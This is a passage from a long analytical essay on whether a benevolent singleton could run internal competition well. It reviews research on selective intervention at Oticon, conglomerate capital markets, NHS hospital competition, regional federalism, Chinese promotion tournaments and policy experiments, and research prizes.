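*Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (Foss, 2001) explains Williamson's answer that nobody would believe a boss's promise to step in only for good reasons. A boss who can step in for good reasons can also step in for bad ones, and courts will not enforce a boss's promise to subordinates. In 1949, Mises made a similar point about market socialism, arguing that managers will not take a long view if planners can always overrule them.

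Even sensible interventions can discourage effort. Suppose a team will work hard on a project only if it expects a bonus of more than 30, and finishing the project earns it 50. Without interruptions, the team makes the effort. Now suppose headquarters interrupts half of all projects, each time because it has found a better use for the staff. The expected bonus falls to 25, so teams stop making the effort. Compensating interrupted teams does not help if headquarters cannot tell which ones were working hard, because idle teams collect the money too. A larger bonus for finished projects would restore the incentive, but it would also give headquarters more to gain by interrupting a project just before the bonus fell due.

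Williamson called selective intervention impossible, but Foss thinks this goes too far, because firms delegate decisions all the time. A boss who expects to work with the same people for years may let a bad project run to keep their trust. Whether this lasts depends on how patient the boss is and how readily subordinates forgive an exception. Foss adds that the problem may be worse in practice, because even people on a flat wage lose motivation when somebody overrules them arbitrarily, and because managers tend to overrate their own judgement.

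A benevolent singleton would not interrupt a project to avoid paying a bonus, and it might judge projects very well. But teams would still lose their projects when it had good reasons to step in, and no higher court could hold it to a promise.

### Oticon's spaghetti organisation

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, set up something close to an internal market in 1991. Its market share had fallen from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987. Around 1980, most of its managers and developers had expected in-the-ear hearing aids to fail. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988 and began by cutting costs, approving even trivial expenses himself. He then abolished the departments and most job titles, and called the result the "spaghetti organisation".

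At Oticon, anyone could propose a project and recruit colleagues on an electronic noticeboard. Employees chose which projects to join, and at first Kolind required everyone to have at least three jobs, two of them outside their main skill. Project leaders managed as they liked and negotiated their staff's pay. A committee of Kolind and three other managers approved any project that fitted the company's business and was expected to earn a positive return over three years at a discount rate of 30 per cent. The committee reviewed each project every three months.

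Oticon's results improved at first. It revived in-the-ear designs that the old organisation had shelved, halved its development time and launched 15 new products after several years without any. Between 1991 and 1996 its revenue more than doubled, and its profit margin rose from 1.8 to 12.8 per cent. The reorganisation may not explain all of this improvement. MultiFocus, the first fully self-adjusting hearing aid, came out in 1991, so much of the work on it was probably done before the reorganisation.

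The committee often stopped approved projects or moved their staff because technology had changed, a project had taken an unexpected direction, or the original idea now looked poor. It published no general plans, reasoning that they would soon be out of date. Employees whom Kolind had told to act like entrepreneurs found that their projects could end at any time. In 1995 they aired their anger at a meeting called "Take shots at top management!", where they complained that Oticon was much better at starting projects than at finishing them.

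Competition between projects also set colleagues against one another. Project leaders poached each other's staff, so nobody could be sure of having the people to finish a job. Some teams held back knowledge because they were competing for the same resources. Others lobbied the committee for high priority, which attracted better people. None of this was sabotage, but withholding a useful result can slow a rival team as much as damaging its equipment.

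From 1996, Oticon moved to a more conventional structure. Senior managers now proposed most projects, a new unit appointed the project leaders, and three business teams added a layer of management. Oticon examined projects more carefully before approving them and then rarely stopped them. Knowledge sharing became the most important factor in employees' pay rises.

Foss thinks the committee's interventions were probably the main reason for the retreat. Poor coordination is another strong candidate. Oticon had about 70 projects running but kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest, and many employees joined more projects than they had time for. Foss argues that a simple limit on the number of projects per person could have fixed this without a reorganisation. But the two explanations are hard to separate, because managers who could not measure what teams were doing had more reason to intervene.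 Much of the old system may also have depended on Kolind, who was increasingly busy with companies Oticon had bought.

Another possibility is that the spaghetti organisation was never meant to last. Nickerson and Zenger argue that a firm can gain by alternating between two stable structures, since neither alone provides the right mix of order and novelty. On this view, Kolind's experiment disrupted a rigid company and had served its purpose by 1996. Oticon's revenue and profits continued to grow afterwards. Foss notes that by 2001 Oticon had produced nothing as radical as its 1996 digital hearing aid, but that product had itself come five years after MultiFocus.

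Oticon is one company, and Foss worked mainly from other people's accounts, supplemented by interviews with Kolind and the head of personnel. Still, the case shows a tension between keeping people's trust and weeding out poor projects, both of which a singleton would need to do. Oticon regained its employees' trust by rarely stopping projects. Because that would normally invite poor ones, it came to rely on screening projects before they started, as central planners did.

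More intervention does not always make an organisation work worse. In a later post, *More on Selective Intervention*, Foss describes a study with Nell, Pedersen and Glock of 528 units in a European financial firm. Units carried out the firm's strategy better where staff saw headquarters intervening often, perhaps because frequent intervention was predictable and made priorities clear. But the study measured only how well units followed headquarters' strategy, not whether they found ideas that headquarters lacked.

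### Headquarters as an investor

A company with several divisions also has an internal capital market, in which headquarters collects the money and decides which divisions get it. *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Stein, 1997) argues for this arrangement. Suppose a phone maker and a typewriter maker each have 50 to invest, and each unit invested returns 1.3 in phones and 0.9 in typewriters. As separate firms, they end up with a total of 110. A common headquarters could put all 100 into phones and get 130. A bank could refuse to lend to the typewriter maker, but it has no right to take the firm's money and give it to another firm.

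Stein calls this winner-picking, and finds that it may work better when headquarters oversees a few similar projects. If headquarters overrates every phone project by a fifth, it will still rank them correctly against one another, but it may choose a phone project over a better hearing aid project. A singleton would have to compare projects of every kind. It might understand each field far better than a human manager does, but an error about a whole field could still misdirect a lot of money.

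Moving money to the most profitable division can also weaken division managers' incentives. Brusco and Panunzi show in *Reallocation of Corporate Resources and Managerial Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* that this can happen when managers value having money to control, even if headquarters always moves the money to the right place.

Many conglomerates seem to have favored divisions with poor prospects instead of picking winners. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II* (Scharfstein, 1998) compares the divisions of 165 American conglomerates in 1979 with independent firms in the same industries. It measures an industry's prospects by Tobin's q, the market value of its firms relative to the value of their assets. In manufacturing, the conglomerates' divisions tended to invest less than independent firms in industries with good prospects and more in industries with poor ones.

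Scharfstein called this levelling "socialism". It was strongest in small divisions and in companies whose managers owned few shares, which suggests that managers were not acting in the shareholders' interest. By 1994 only 53 of the 165 conglomerates were still independent and diversified. Another 55 had sold unrelated divisions to concentrate on one business, 55 had been bought, and two had been liquidated. The firms that narrowed their focus then invested more like independent firms.

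One theory is that this corporate socialism is a response to a commitment problem. In a model by Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, headquarters cannot commit to letting a successful division keep its profits, because the divisions bargain over them later. Suppose a division can earn 100 from its best project but expects to lose 40 to other divisions. It would rather choose a project that earns only 70 if it can easily keep those profits, so the company earns 30 less. This problem is greatest when some divisions have much better prospects than others, so headquarters moves capital from strong divisions to weak ones to narrow the gap. *A q Theory of Internal Capital Markets* (Dai, Giroud and colleagues, 2024) summarises other models, in which headquarters favours weak divisions to stop their managers from wasting time on lobbying.

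### Evidence that headquarters can pick winners

Other studies found that headquarters did much better. Maksimovic and Phillips (2002), in *Do Conglomerate Firms Allocate Resources Inefficiently Across Industries?*, used factory-level data and found that most conglomerates grew as a profit-maximising firm would. In their model, a firm expands in its best industry until further growth there becomes too costly, then enters another where it is less productive. A secondary division that invests less than a specialist rival may therefore be investing the right amount.

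Khanna and Tice (2001), in *The Bright Side of Internal Capital Markets*, examined how discount retailers responded when Walmart entered their areas. They compared 24 independent discount chains with 25 that belonged to diversified companies. The diversified companies were quicker to decide whether to leave or stay and compete, their investment depended more on how productive their shops were, and they moved money away from failing discount divisions. But their shops were already more productive before Walmart arrived, so better managers may explain part of the difference. Sapienza (2001), in *Discussion*, questioned whether Walmart's arrival surprised the existing chains. If they expected it, some may have adjusted before the study began measuring their response.

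A study of cancer drugs by Guedj and Scharfstein bears directly on whether a large funder can close failures. *Conglomerate Firms, Internal Capital Markets, and the Theory of the Firm* (Maksimovic and Phillips, 2013) reports its finding that small firms, which typically had one drug, were more likely than large firms to move a drug to the next stage of trials after early tests. The small firms' drugs then did considerably worse. The pattern was strongest among small firms with plenty of cash. A single project can therefore have a soft budget constraint even without a central funder, if its managers have money and nothing else to work on, whereas a large firm can stop one drug and give its staff another.

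The debate over conglomerates also concerned their stock market value. In the 1990s two influential studies found that investors valued conglomerates less than similar collections of specialised firms. This discount may not show that internal capital markets waste money, because firms do not diversify at random. Campa and Kedia, and separately Villalonga, found that the discount shrank, and sometimes became a premium, once they allowed for the kinds of firm that diversify. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf found that most of the fall in value after a diversifying purchase arose because the acquired business was already cheap for its industry. Villalonga also found a premium for conglomerates after using census data to identify specialised firms more accurately.

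Maksimovic and Phillips conclude that the case against conglomerates has become much weaker. They had taken a side in the debate they were reviewing, but the selection problem is real, and a low share price is indirect evidence of poor investment. Dai and colleagues find support for both the favourable and the unfavourable theories.

The most useful study for an overseer may be one by Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, who obtained the internal budgets of a single European conglomerate with 22 business units and information on the managers who ran them. In the ordinary budget, which was set through a formal process, money went to the units with the best prospects, and a manager's power within the company made no detectable difference. But when headquarters received unexpected cash from selling stakes in other businesses, powerful managers got more of it than their units' prospects justified.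 A singleton that grew very rich might have such windfalls all the time, and so might often face the same problem.

Internal capital markets seem most useful when outside finance is disrupted. Matvos and Seru, in *Resource Allocation within Firms and Financial Market Dislocation*, found that conglomerates shifted money between industries in response to financial shocks. Maksimovic and Phillips report that Matvos and Seru's simulation suggests these transfers offset 16 to 30 per cent of the financial stress. The same model implies that conglomerates may invest inefficiently in normal times.

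### Two hospital markets

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried competition between hospitals twice. In 1991 the government introduced an internal market in which public buyers negotiated with hospitals over price as well as quality. The government promoted this market until 1995, then played it down, and discouraged it after 1997.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes as a natural experiment. They compared hospitals that had many rivals within a 30-minute drive with hospitals that had few, from 1991 to 1999, and measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died. Death rates were higher where competition was stronger, and the gap was widest around 1995, when the government was promoting competition most. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outnumbered the lives saved by better technology.

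The published version, Propper, Burgess and Gossage's *Competition and quality*, reports that competition also shortened waiting times. Buyers could easily see waiting times and prices but had little information about death rates, so hospitals may have shifted effort from what buyers could not see to what they could. Propper and colleagues accept that overall quality might have risen if other services improved enough.

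The second experiment began in 2006, when the government gave all patients a choice of hospital for planned treatment. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* says the reforms replaced negotiated prices with fixed ones and required that patients be offered a choice of five hospitals. Hospitals were paid for each patient they treated, so they earned more by attracting more patients, but they could not do so by charging less.

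In *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011), Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues studied about 430,000 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. Every area got the reform at once, so with no untouched group available, they compared areas where patients had several hospitals within reach with areas where they had few. Before the reform, death rates were falling at about the same speed in both. Afterwards they fell faster where patients had more choice, by 0.31 percentage points more a year in an area one standard deviation more competitive. The average death rate over the period was about 14 per cent. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year.

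People having a heart attack do not compare hospitals, so the proposed explanation is that competing for planned operations may have led hospitals to improve their management, which would have helped emergency patients too. Emergency deaths are a useful measure because a hospital cannot easily improve its figures by attracting healthier patients.

The main worry is that competitive areas are often cities, where care might have improved for other reasons. Cooper and colleagues tested this by replacing hospital competition with competition between local secondary schools, which should not affect heart attacks, and found almost no effect. A simple comparison of cities with other places gave a statistically insignificant estimate about half the size of the main one, which reduces the worry but does not remove it. On three of seven alternative measures of competition, competitive areas had been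 improving slightly more slowly before the reform, so the earlier trends did not match perfectly.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) studied the same reform with a similar design and found that patients in areas with more scope for competition became less likely to die and left hospital sooner, at no extra cost. According to a summary of the paper, a ten-point rise in an index of market concentration increased heart-attack deaths by 2.46 per cent. A ten-point fall shortened hospital stays by a quarter of a day. Propper also worked on the critical study from the 1990s, so the opposite results are less likely to simply reflect researchers' prior opinions.

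Bevan and Skellern reviewed the evidence from both periods and questioned whether it supported the government's later plans to extend competition. The evidence calls for caution partly because the two hospital markets differed in much more than price. The second came with a large increase in NHS spending, more published information and choice by patients themselves. Cooper and colleagues report a near-consensus that the first market never gave hospitals strong financial incentives, which makes it a weak test of competition.

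### Why the fixed price matters

When buyers negotiate prices and cannot see quality well, a hospital can win a contract by spending less on care and offering a lower price. Under a fixed price, it can still keep any savings, but it cannot use them to undercut a better hospital.

The price also has to be high enough to make improvements worthwhile. Suppose an operation costs a hospital 80 and the government pays 100. If an improvement costs 300 a year and attracts 20 more patients a year, those patients bring in 400 after the cost of treating them, so the hospital makes the improvement. At a price of 90, they would bring in only 200, so it would not. At 75, the hospital would lose money on each extra patient.

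American evidence fits this reasoning. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, also pays hospitals fixed prices. Cooper and colleagues cite a study of Medicare by Kessler and McClellan, which found that competition had an unclear effect on heart-attack deaths in the 1980s but reduced them in the 1990s. Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition increased deaths among Medicare patients in California, and attributed this to payments that were too low.

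A singleton could collect better cost data than any health ministry and might set such prices well. But a fixed price works only for a service the overseer can already describe. A newly invented treatment is not on the price list, so somebody has to decide whether to add it.

### Where the overseer stops choosing

The English government set the prices and then let patients and their doctors choose between hospitals. At Oticon, the committee that wrote the rules also kept choosing among projects after they had started. This is probably the most important difference between the two designs, but it cannot explain the poor results of the 1990s hospital market, where public agencies did the buying. Those results seem to have depended a lot on what information the buyers had. Patients choosing after 2006 could see published waiting times and death rates, and their family doctors could learn from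 how earlier patients had fared.

A singleton could copy this by giving people vouchers for schools, clinics or research and letting them choose the providers. It would not have to promise to judge each contest fairly, because the voucher holders would decide who wins. It would still control the vouchers and the list of approved providers, and it could end the arrangement, as the government began to do with the first hospital market after six years.

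Foss suggests ways for managers to keep themselves from intervening. They can choose not to know the details of projects, put layers of management between themselves and the teams, or announce a policy of restraint so publicly that breaking it would embarrass them. These methods suit human managers better than a superintelligence, which could probably learn the details whenever it wanted and might not feel embarrassed. A singleton would do better to decide its grounds for intervention before a contest starts, much as the European conglomerate did with its ordinary budget, and to let somebody else apply them.

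None of this forces failing units to close. The hospital reforms seem to have worked mostly by making hospitals try harder, and the government sometimes dismissed the managers of a poorly performing hospital instead of shutting it. Bloom and colleagues used local politics to predict how many hospitals an area would have, because governments avoid closing hospitals where it might lose them votes.

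## Regions competing under one government

English patients could choose their hospital, but one government still set the prices and the taxes that paid for care. People have a wider choice if they can move between regions with different taxes, services and laws. A singleton could offer that choice by giving regions their own budgets and letting them compete for residents and investment.

### Choosing where to live

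Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered the economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson, who held that no market could determine how much to spend on shared goods such as parks and police. If a town asks residents what a new park is worth to them, they have a reason to give a low figure, since they hope to enjoy it while others pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want from local government by moving. A family that cares about schools picks a town that spends heavily on them, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course.

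His model makes seven assumptions. People can move freely, know what every community offers, have many communities to choose from, and get their income from dividends, so they need not live near a job. No community's services help or harm its neighbours. Each community has an ideal size, because something in it, such as a beach, cannot grow. Communities below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to lose them.

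Tiebout knew that moving is expensive, so people put up with some services they dislike. He also knew that a town benefits when its neighbour sprays its elms against disease and suffers when its neighbour's policing is poor, so some services may need a higher authority. His assumption that everyone is well informed may be less of a problem. Drawing on a survey of over 500 households, *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* argues that a few informed people who shop around can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everybody.

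A singleton could bring the world much closer to Tiebout's assumptions by opening borders, paying moving costs and giving everyone an income that did not depend on a local job. But in his model, each community offers a fixed package to people whose preferences are also fixed. The model therefore explains how people sort themselves among existing kinds of town, but not how anyone would think of a new kind.

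### What to leave to the regions

The economist Wallace Oates extended Tiebout's idea, and Fischel, in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, credits this work with making the model widely known. Oates's decentralisation theorem of 1972 compares regions that choose their own level of a service with a central government that provides the same level everywhere. If the central government has no cost advantage and the service does not affect neighbouring regions, local choice is at least as good, and it is better when regions want different levels of the service.

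Suppose a mountain town needs ten snowploughs and a coastal town needs two. If the central government sends six to each, the mountain town is four short and the coastal town has four idle. But if each town buys its own and people from other towns also use the mountain roads, the mountain town may buy too few because it ignores the benefit to them.

Oates's theorem gives a superintelligent singleton little reason to decentralise, because the singleton could supply each town differently, sending ten ploughs to one and two to another. The remaining reasons are that it might not know what each region wants, and that regions might try things it would not have tried.

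### A centre that cannot overrule at will

Regions will experiment only if they expect to keep the results. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, Weingast (1995) argues that markets need a government that cannot confiscate wealth, and that federalism helped restrain governments in eighteenth-century England and in the United States. He calls this kind of federalism "market-preserving".

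An article on Russia from the Hoover Institution gives four conditions for competition between regions under one government. Regions have the main authority over their own economies. The centre maintains a common market, so that regions cannot shut out one another's goods. Regions face hard budget limits. Institutions protect the regions' powers, so that the centre cannot take them back at will.

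The other three conditions do little without this protection. A region that spends ten years building a port needs to know that the centre will not then take the revenue. According to the Hoover Institution article, Moscow could change the rules afterwards and tended to penalise regions that prospered. The regions responded by hiding revenue and resisting Moscow's policies, including many that would have helped the whole country. This is the same problem of selective intervention that arises with project teams.

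The article points out that the Dutch Republic, England and the United States were each federal when they were the richest country in the world. This is weak evidence, because the countries differed in many other ways and England counts as federal only on a generous definition. The article also lists federal countries that did much worse, including India, Argentina and Brazil, and attributes this to the conditions they lacked.

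Protecting the regions would be especially hard for a singleton. A world republic could give them constitutional rights and let independent courts enforce them against the executive. A single superintelligent ruler would have no court above it, so it would have to bind itself, which is as difficult here as it was with rescues.

### Roads instead of rescues

Competition between regions might make regional governments less willing to bail out failing firms, even if they haven't promised to refuse. Qian and Roland's *Federalism and the Soft Budget Constraint* (1996; journal version 1998) models regions that compete for mobile capital by building infrastructure. The more a region gains from infrastructure, the more it gives up by spending money on a failing firm.

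Suppose a central government divides its budget between roads and schools, and each extra unit spent on either does less good than the one before. At the best split, the last unit spent on each produces a benefit of 1.2. A failing state firm then asks for 1 unit. Saving the firm would produce a benefit of 1.3, so the government pays. The manager expected this, so he or she never made the effort to reorganise the firm.

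Now suppose that regional governments control the money. Each extra unit a region spends on roads also attracts factories from its neighbours, which is worth 0.4 to the region. The region moves money from schools to roads until the last unit spent on roads produces 1.4, made up of a direct benefit of 1.0 and 0.4 from new factories. The last unit spent on schools now produces 1.4 too, because the schools have less money. A rescue worth 1.3 is now worth less than spending on either, so the region refuses it, and managers who foresee the refusal reorganise their firms.

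But every region is building roads for the same reason, so none of them ends up with extra factories. The last unit spent on roads produces only 1.0 for the country, while the same unit spent on schools would have produced 1.4. Maskin and Xu explain that regions overvalue infrastructure because they ignore what their neighbours lose.

This race is awkward for a singleton to regulate because the waste and the discipline have the same cause. If the singleton capped road building at the efficient level, the last unit spent on schools would again produce 1.2, and the region would go back to rescuing firms. Whether the race is worth having depends on how much the country gains when managers reorganise.

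The discipline also depends on where regions can get money. Qian and Roland find that combining regional budgets with central control of the currency may harden budget constraints and reduce inflation. Investors must also be free to choose between regions. If a singleton owned all the capital and decided where to put each factory, regions would have more reason to lobby it than to build good roads.

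In *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments*, Cai and Treisman (2005) doubt that such competition disciplines governments when regions are very unequal. A region with poor land and no port may lose its factories to richer regions no matter what it builds. Its government then has less reason to court investors than it would if capital could not move, and may give up.

### Comparing similar regions

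An overseer can also make regions compete when neither people nor capital can move. It can reward each region's leaders for doing better than the leaders of similar regions, which is called yardstick competition. Tiebout noticed that voters can do something similar, because other towns' costs are on public record and a manager whose town costs much more than its neighbours may lose the job.

Comparing regions helps a government judge their leaders because it removes the luck the regions share. Suppose a region's growth depends on its leader's effort and on luck. Shared luck, such as a world recession, has a variance of 9, and local luck, such as a flood, has a variance of 1. Luck therefore adds a variance of 10 when the leader is judged by growth alone. Subtracting the growth of a similar region removes the shared luck and leaves a variance of 2, the sum of the two regions' local variances.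 If all the luck were local, the comparison would make the judgment less accurate by raising the variance from 10 to 20.

Eric Maskin, Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu argued in 2000 that China was well organised for comparing officials' performance. The Soviet Union ran its economy through specialised ministries, and it is hard to compare the head of a steel ministry with the head of a textile ministry. Chinese provinces each contained many industries, so their leaders faced more similar conditions. Data from China supported the assumption that regions were easier to compare than industries.

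Yardstick competition works best when regions are alike, but discovery needs regions that try different things. If one province replaced half its secondary schooling with apprenticeships, growth figures for the next few years would be weak evidence of whether its governor had done well. A governor who wanted promotion might prefer to follow the same policies as other provinces and carry them out slightly better. A singleton could wait longer and measure more, but it would still have to decide which results counted as better.

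### Promotion tournaments in China

Many economists have attributed China's growth to a tournament in which local officials competed for promotion by making their economies grow. In *Political turnover and economic performance*, Li and Zhou (2005) studied top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995 and found that those whose provinces performed better economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts.

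Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) reached a very different conclusion about the party's Central Committee in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party*. According to Good Authority's *How to get ahead in China's Communist Party*, they found no evidence that strong growth brought higher rank at any party congress of the reform era. They found that ties to top leaders, education and the revenue a province collected all mattered for rank.

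These findings may both be right, since they concern different periods and different measures of success. Li and Zhou's result could also arise if powerful patrons sent their favourites to provinces that were about to boom. *Are Factions Self-Enforcing Contracts* (2016) reviews the dispute and describes some correlation between growth and promotion for provincial leaders. It describes more robust evidence that growth affects the positions of lower-level officials, though not always through promotion. Other work it cites suggests that factional ties may matter more than growth.

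The tournament for growth was therefore probably real for many mayors and county heads, but doubtful near the top. That difference would make sense if rulers worried about their own position. In the factional account, officials whom a patron has helped take the patron's side in internal struggles, and a provincial governor is a more useful ally than a county head. A singleton that nobody could overthrow would have less need to promote officials for their loyalty, but one run by a human committee might need to do so just as much, because the committee's members could still compete with one another.

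### What the tournaments cost

Officials who compete on growth may borrow to achieve it. *Local Government Debt and Regional Competition in China* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) found that local governments tended to issue debt more aggressively when their growth fell behind their competitors'. This weakens Qian and Roland's mechanism, which relies on regions having limited funds. An official who expects to move on in a few years can also take credit for a new motorway and leave the debt to a successor.

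Competition between regions probably also worsens pollution. A steel mill adds to its own province's growth figures, while some of its smoke drifts into the next province, whose leader is a rival. Regions can also end up copying one another's industries and protecting them. Fang, Li and Wu, in *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism*, argue that such tournaments may allocate resources inefficiently because one region's development affects others. Several provinces might each build a car industry and together create the kind of overcapacity behind the price wars that Beijing is now trying to stop.

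Officials can also make up the figures. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a north-eastern province, admitted that the province had falsified its fiscal data from 2011 to 2014. A singleton with its own sensors could prevent much of this, but better measurement would not make a governor care about the air in the neighbouring province.

A less obvious drawback is that rivals learn less from one another. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced policies through 3.7 million Chinese documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 per cent of new policy ideas began with local governments, and two-thirds of those spread to several other prefectures within three years. But cities were less likely to copy each other when their leaders were close competitors, with similar ages, education and careers. Shanghai auctions car licence plates, for example, while Beijing uses a lottery.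 Leaders with similar backgrounds are the easiest for an overseer to compare, so better yardstick competition may mean fewer good ideas spread.

Luo and colleagues also found that new adoptions of a policy fell by about 40 per cent after the official who created it left office. Officials had evidently been promoting their own policies, and a useful policy could spread more slowly once its creator left.

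### How Beijing learned from local experiments

China's central government often tries a policy in a few places before extending it to the whole country. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls this "experimentation under hierarchy". *Institutionalized trial and error* describes his account, in which local officials start most of the projects, often with a patron higher up, and central leaders then decide which lessons to spread.

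In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to reconstruct 633 policy experiments involving 98 central ministries and commissions between 1980 and 2020. The average experiment had more than two rounds and lasted just over two years. About 46 per cent of the experiments never became national policy.

Under the central planning agency's own guidance, test sites should be fairly representative. But in 81 per cent of the experiments, the sites were richer on average than the places left out, and in about half the experiments they differed from those places by more than chance would easily explain. The bias was larger when Beijing was less certain beforehand that it would adopt the policy, which is when a fair test would have been most useful.

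Careers explain much of this. Local politicians who took part in a successful experiment were 22 per cent more likely to be promoted, and prefectures joined more experiments when their leaders had stronger prospects of promotion. When someone who had worked in a province became a minister, their ministry assigned that province about 29 per cent more experiments. Wang and Yang estimate that such conflicts of interest account for nearly half the bias towards richer sites. Beijing also avoided places with recent unrest.

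Local governments worked unusually hard to make the trials succeed. During an experiment, they spent about 5 per cent more in the policy area being tested, but governments elsewhere did not do the same when the policy became national.

Beijing did not fully allow for this. Wang and Yang studied land-sale windfalls that some test counties received because of their terrain and changes in interest rates. When such a windfall doubled a county's land revenue, the policy on trial there became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. A change of local leader that raised career incentives by one standard deviation increased the chance by 7.1 percentage points. Both events were unrelated to the quality of the policy.

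On average, a policy's effect on local growth was 74 per cent smaller once it spread beyond the test sites. Places that resembled the test sites gained more than others, so the system tended to select policies that suited richer regions.

One long experiment gave counties more control over their finances. The first counties to join were rich and benefited, but poorer counties that joined later did worse. Wang and Yang project that extending the reform to every county would have had no net effect, with gains in some places and losses in others. The experiment ended in 2015 after more than ten rounds, and the government did not adopt the reform nationwide. Trying the policy in many different places seems to have prevented a mistake that the early results would have encouraged.

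Wang and Yang do not estimate whether China would have done better without experiments, and a biased trial may still be much better than none. They study only experiments that the central government endorsed, so they cannot tell from their data how many local ideas the government rejected or never noticed.

A superintelligent overseer could correct many of these errors with ordinary good research practice. It could choose trial sites at random, keep spending there the same as elsewhere, and adjust for windfalls. It would have more trouble stopping ambitious officials from giving a trial their best staff and closest attention, although it could judge the policy again after those officials had left. These corrections would help it evaluate the policies it tried, but would not lead it to try policies it disliked.

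### Rewards for obedience

Since 2013 Beijing has changed what officials compete over. Luo and colleagues find that a one-standard-deviation increase in local policy innovation used to raise an official's promotion prospects by about 8 per cent. That advantage then disappeared, and quick, thorough compliance with central orders began to raise promotion prospects by a similar amount. Local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word, and the average directive spread to nearly three times as many prefectures.

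New experiments became rarer as well. Wang and Yang count 76 in 2013, the most in any year, and little more than half that number by 2020. They attribute part of the fall to ministries taking direct control of their local offices, which moved China closer to the specialised Soviet structure that Maskin, Qian and Xu had contrasted with China's.

Luo and colleagues estimate that industrial policies from the centre were 18 to 22 per cent less suited to local industries and investment. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to. Central control also reduced the rivalry that had stopped cities from learning from one another, but its estimated costs, including about 400 billion yuan in lost output, were more than four times as large as that benefit. These figures cover only economic results, and Beijing may have wanted tighter control for other reasons.

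Both datasets end in 2020, so they do not measure how strong the new incentives are in 2026. But Luo and colleagues still describe the shift as China's current direction. The market regulator's promise to act against local protectionism shows that local rivalry has not disappeared.

China's regions competed and experimented for more than three decades without the firm legal protection that Weingast's theory requires, so a tolerant centre can be enough for a long time. But the regions had no way to keep their freedom when the centre changed its mind. Beijing changed the grounds for promotion, and ambitious officials adjusted, so it did not have to abolish local governments or forbid them to experiment.

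## Prizes and tournaments set by a central authority

Chinese officials competed for promotion over many years, and Beijing could change what counted as success. A prize can be much simpler. A sponsor names a problem, says what it will pay for a solution, and lets people try. A singleton could offer prizes on a scale that no government or foundation could match.

### What a sponsor has to know

A sponsor that wants inventions could instead grant patents, which make an inventor the only seller for a time, or pay a chosen team under a research contract. In 1983 the economist Brian Wright analysed how this choice depends on who knows what an invention will cost and what it will be worth. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002) follow the same approach in *Intellectual Property*. If everyone knew both figures, the sponsor should pick the best projects and pay for them out of general taxation. Patents would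 be worse because the inventor would charge a monopoly price, and some people who could have benefited would not buy.

Patents are more useful when firms know the costs and benefits and the sponsor does not, because a firm that chooses badly loses its own money. A prize works well when the sponsor knows an invention's value but not its cost. The kettle invention described earlier was worth 450 to society and could earn an inventor 400 in royalties. If the sponsor offers a prize of 450, anyone who can do the research for less has a reason to try, and every firm can then use the method for free. But a sponsor that overestimated the value at 600 might get an invention that cost 500 to develop, more than it was worth. A sponsor that underestimated the value at 250 would get nothing if the research cost 300, although a patent would have persuaded the inventor to do it.

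Contracts work best when a sponsor, such as a government ordering a fighter jet, decides what it wants and needs to find the right firm to make it. The sponsor can use an auction to find the cheapest firm. However, a fixed payment gives that firm little reason to hurry, so Gallini and Scotchmer favour combining fixed payments with prizes when speed matters.

None of these methods works well when firms hold different pieces of the information. Suppose one firm has a cheap way to make a vaccine but expects little demand, while another expects high demand but has only an expensive method. Neither goes ahead, although the first would if it knew what the second knew. Scotchmer designed a contract that can combine this information, but it may require firms to pay the government, or the government to pay firms that do no research. A singleton could enforce these payments much more easily than ordinary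 governments, which would find it hard.

### Paying people by rank

Sponsors can often tell which of two pieces of work is better more easily than they can measure how good either is. Lazear and Rosen (1981) showed in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* that paying workers by rank can give them the same incentives as paying them by output, provided they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose two welders compete for a bonus, and each extra unit a welder makes raises that welder's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. With a bonus of $50, an extra unit is worth $1 to the welder, the same as if the firm paid $1 per unit. If luck mattered more and an extra unit raised the chance by only 1 point, the bonus would have to be $100 to give the same incentive. If one welder is much better than the other, neither has much reason to try hard, but a firm that knows their abilities can restore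 the incentive by handicapping the better one.

Rank-order pay also rewards sabotage. Reducing a rival's output by one unit improves a worker's chances of winning the bonus as much as producing one more unit, and it may be easier. The economist Junichiro Ishida credits this point to a 1989 paper by Lazear. A smaller bonus would discourage both sabotage and honest work.

The software company TopCoder found a use for this hostility. After its programming contests, entrants can examine one another's code and submit a test they think will break it. They gain 50 points if they are right and lose 25 if they are wrong, so an attack is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in three. TopCoder then adds each successful test to the automatic checks on everybody's code.

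### How many people should enter

Research contracts often fail because the sponsor cannot see how hard researchers are working and a court cannot tell how good the result is. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) shows that a research tournament can solve both problems. The sponsor promises a fixed prize for the best result. It gains nothing by pretending a good result is bad, because it has to pay somebody the same amount anyway. This could help a singleton with no court above it, since everyone could see whether it had paid, though they might find it harder to see whether it had paid the right person.

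The sponsor also has to decide how many entrants to admit. Suppose each entrant spends 0.05 on research and produces a solution whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With n entrants, the best solution is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The fourth entrant raises that from 0.75 to 0.80, which just covers the cost of the research, but a fifth would add only about 0.03.

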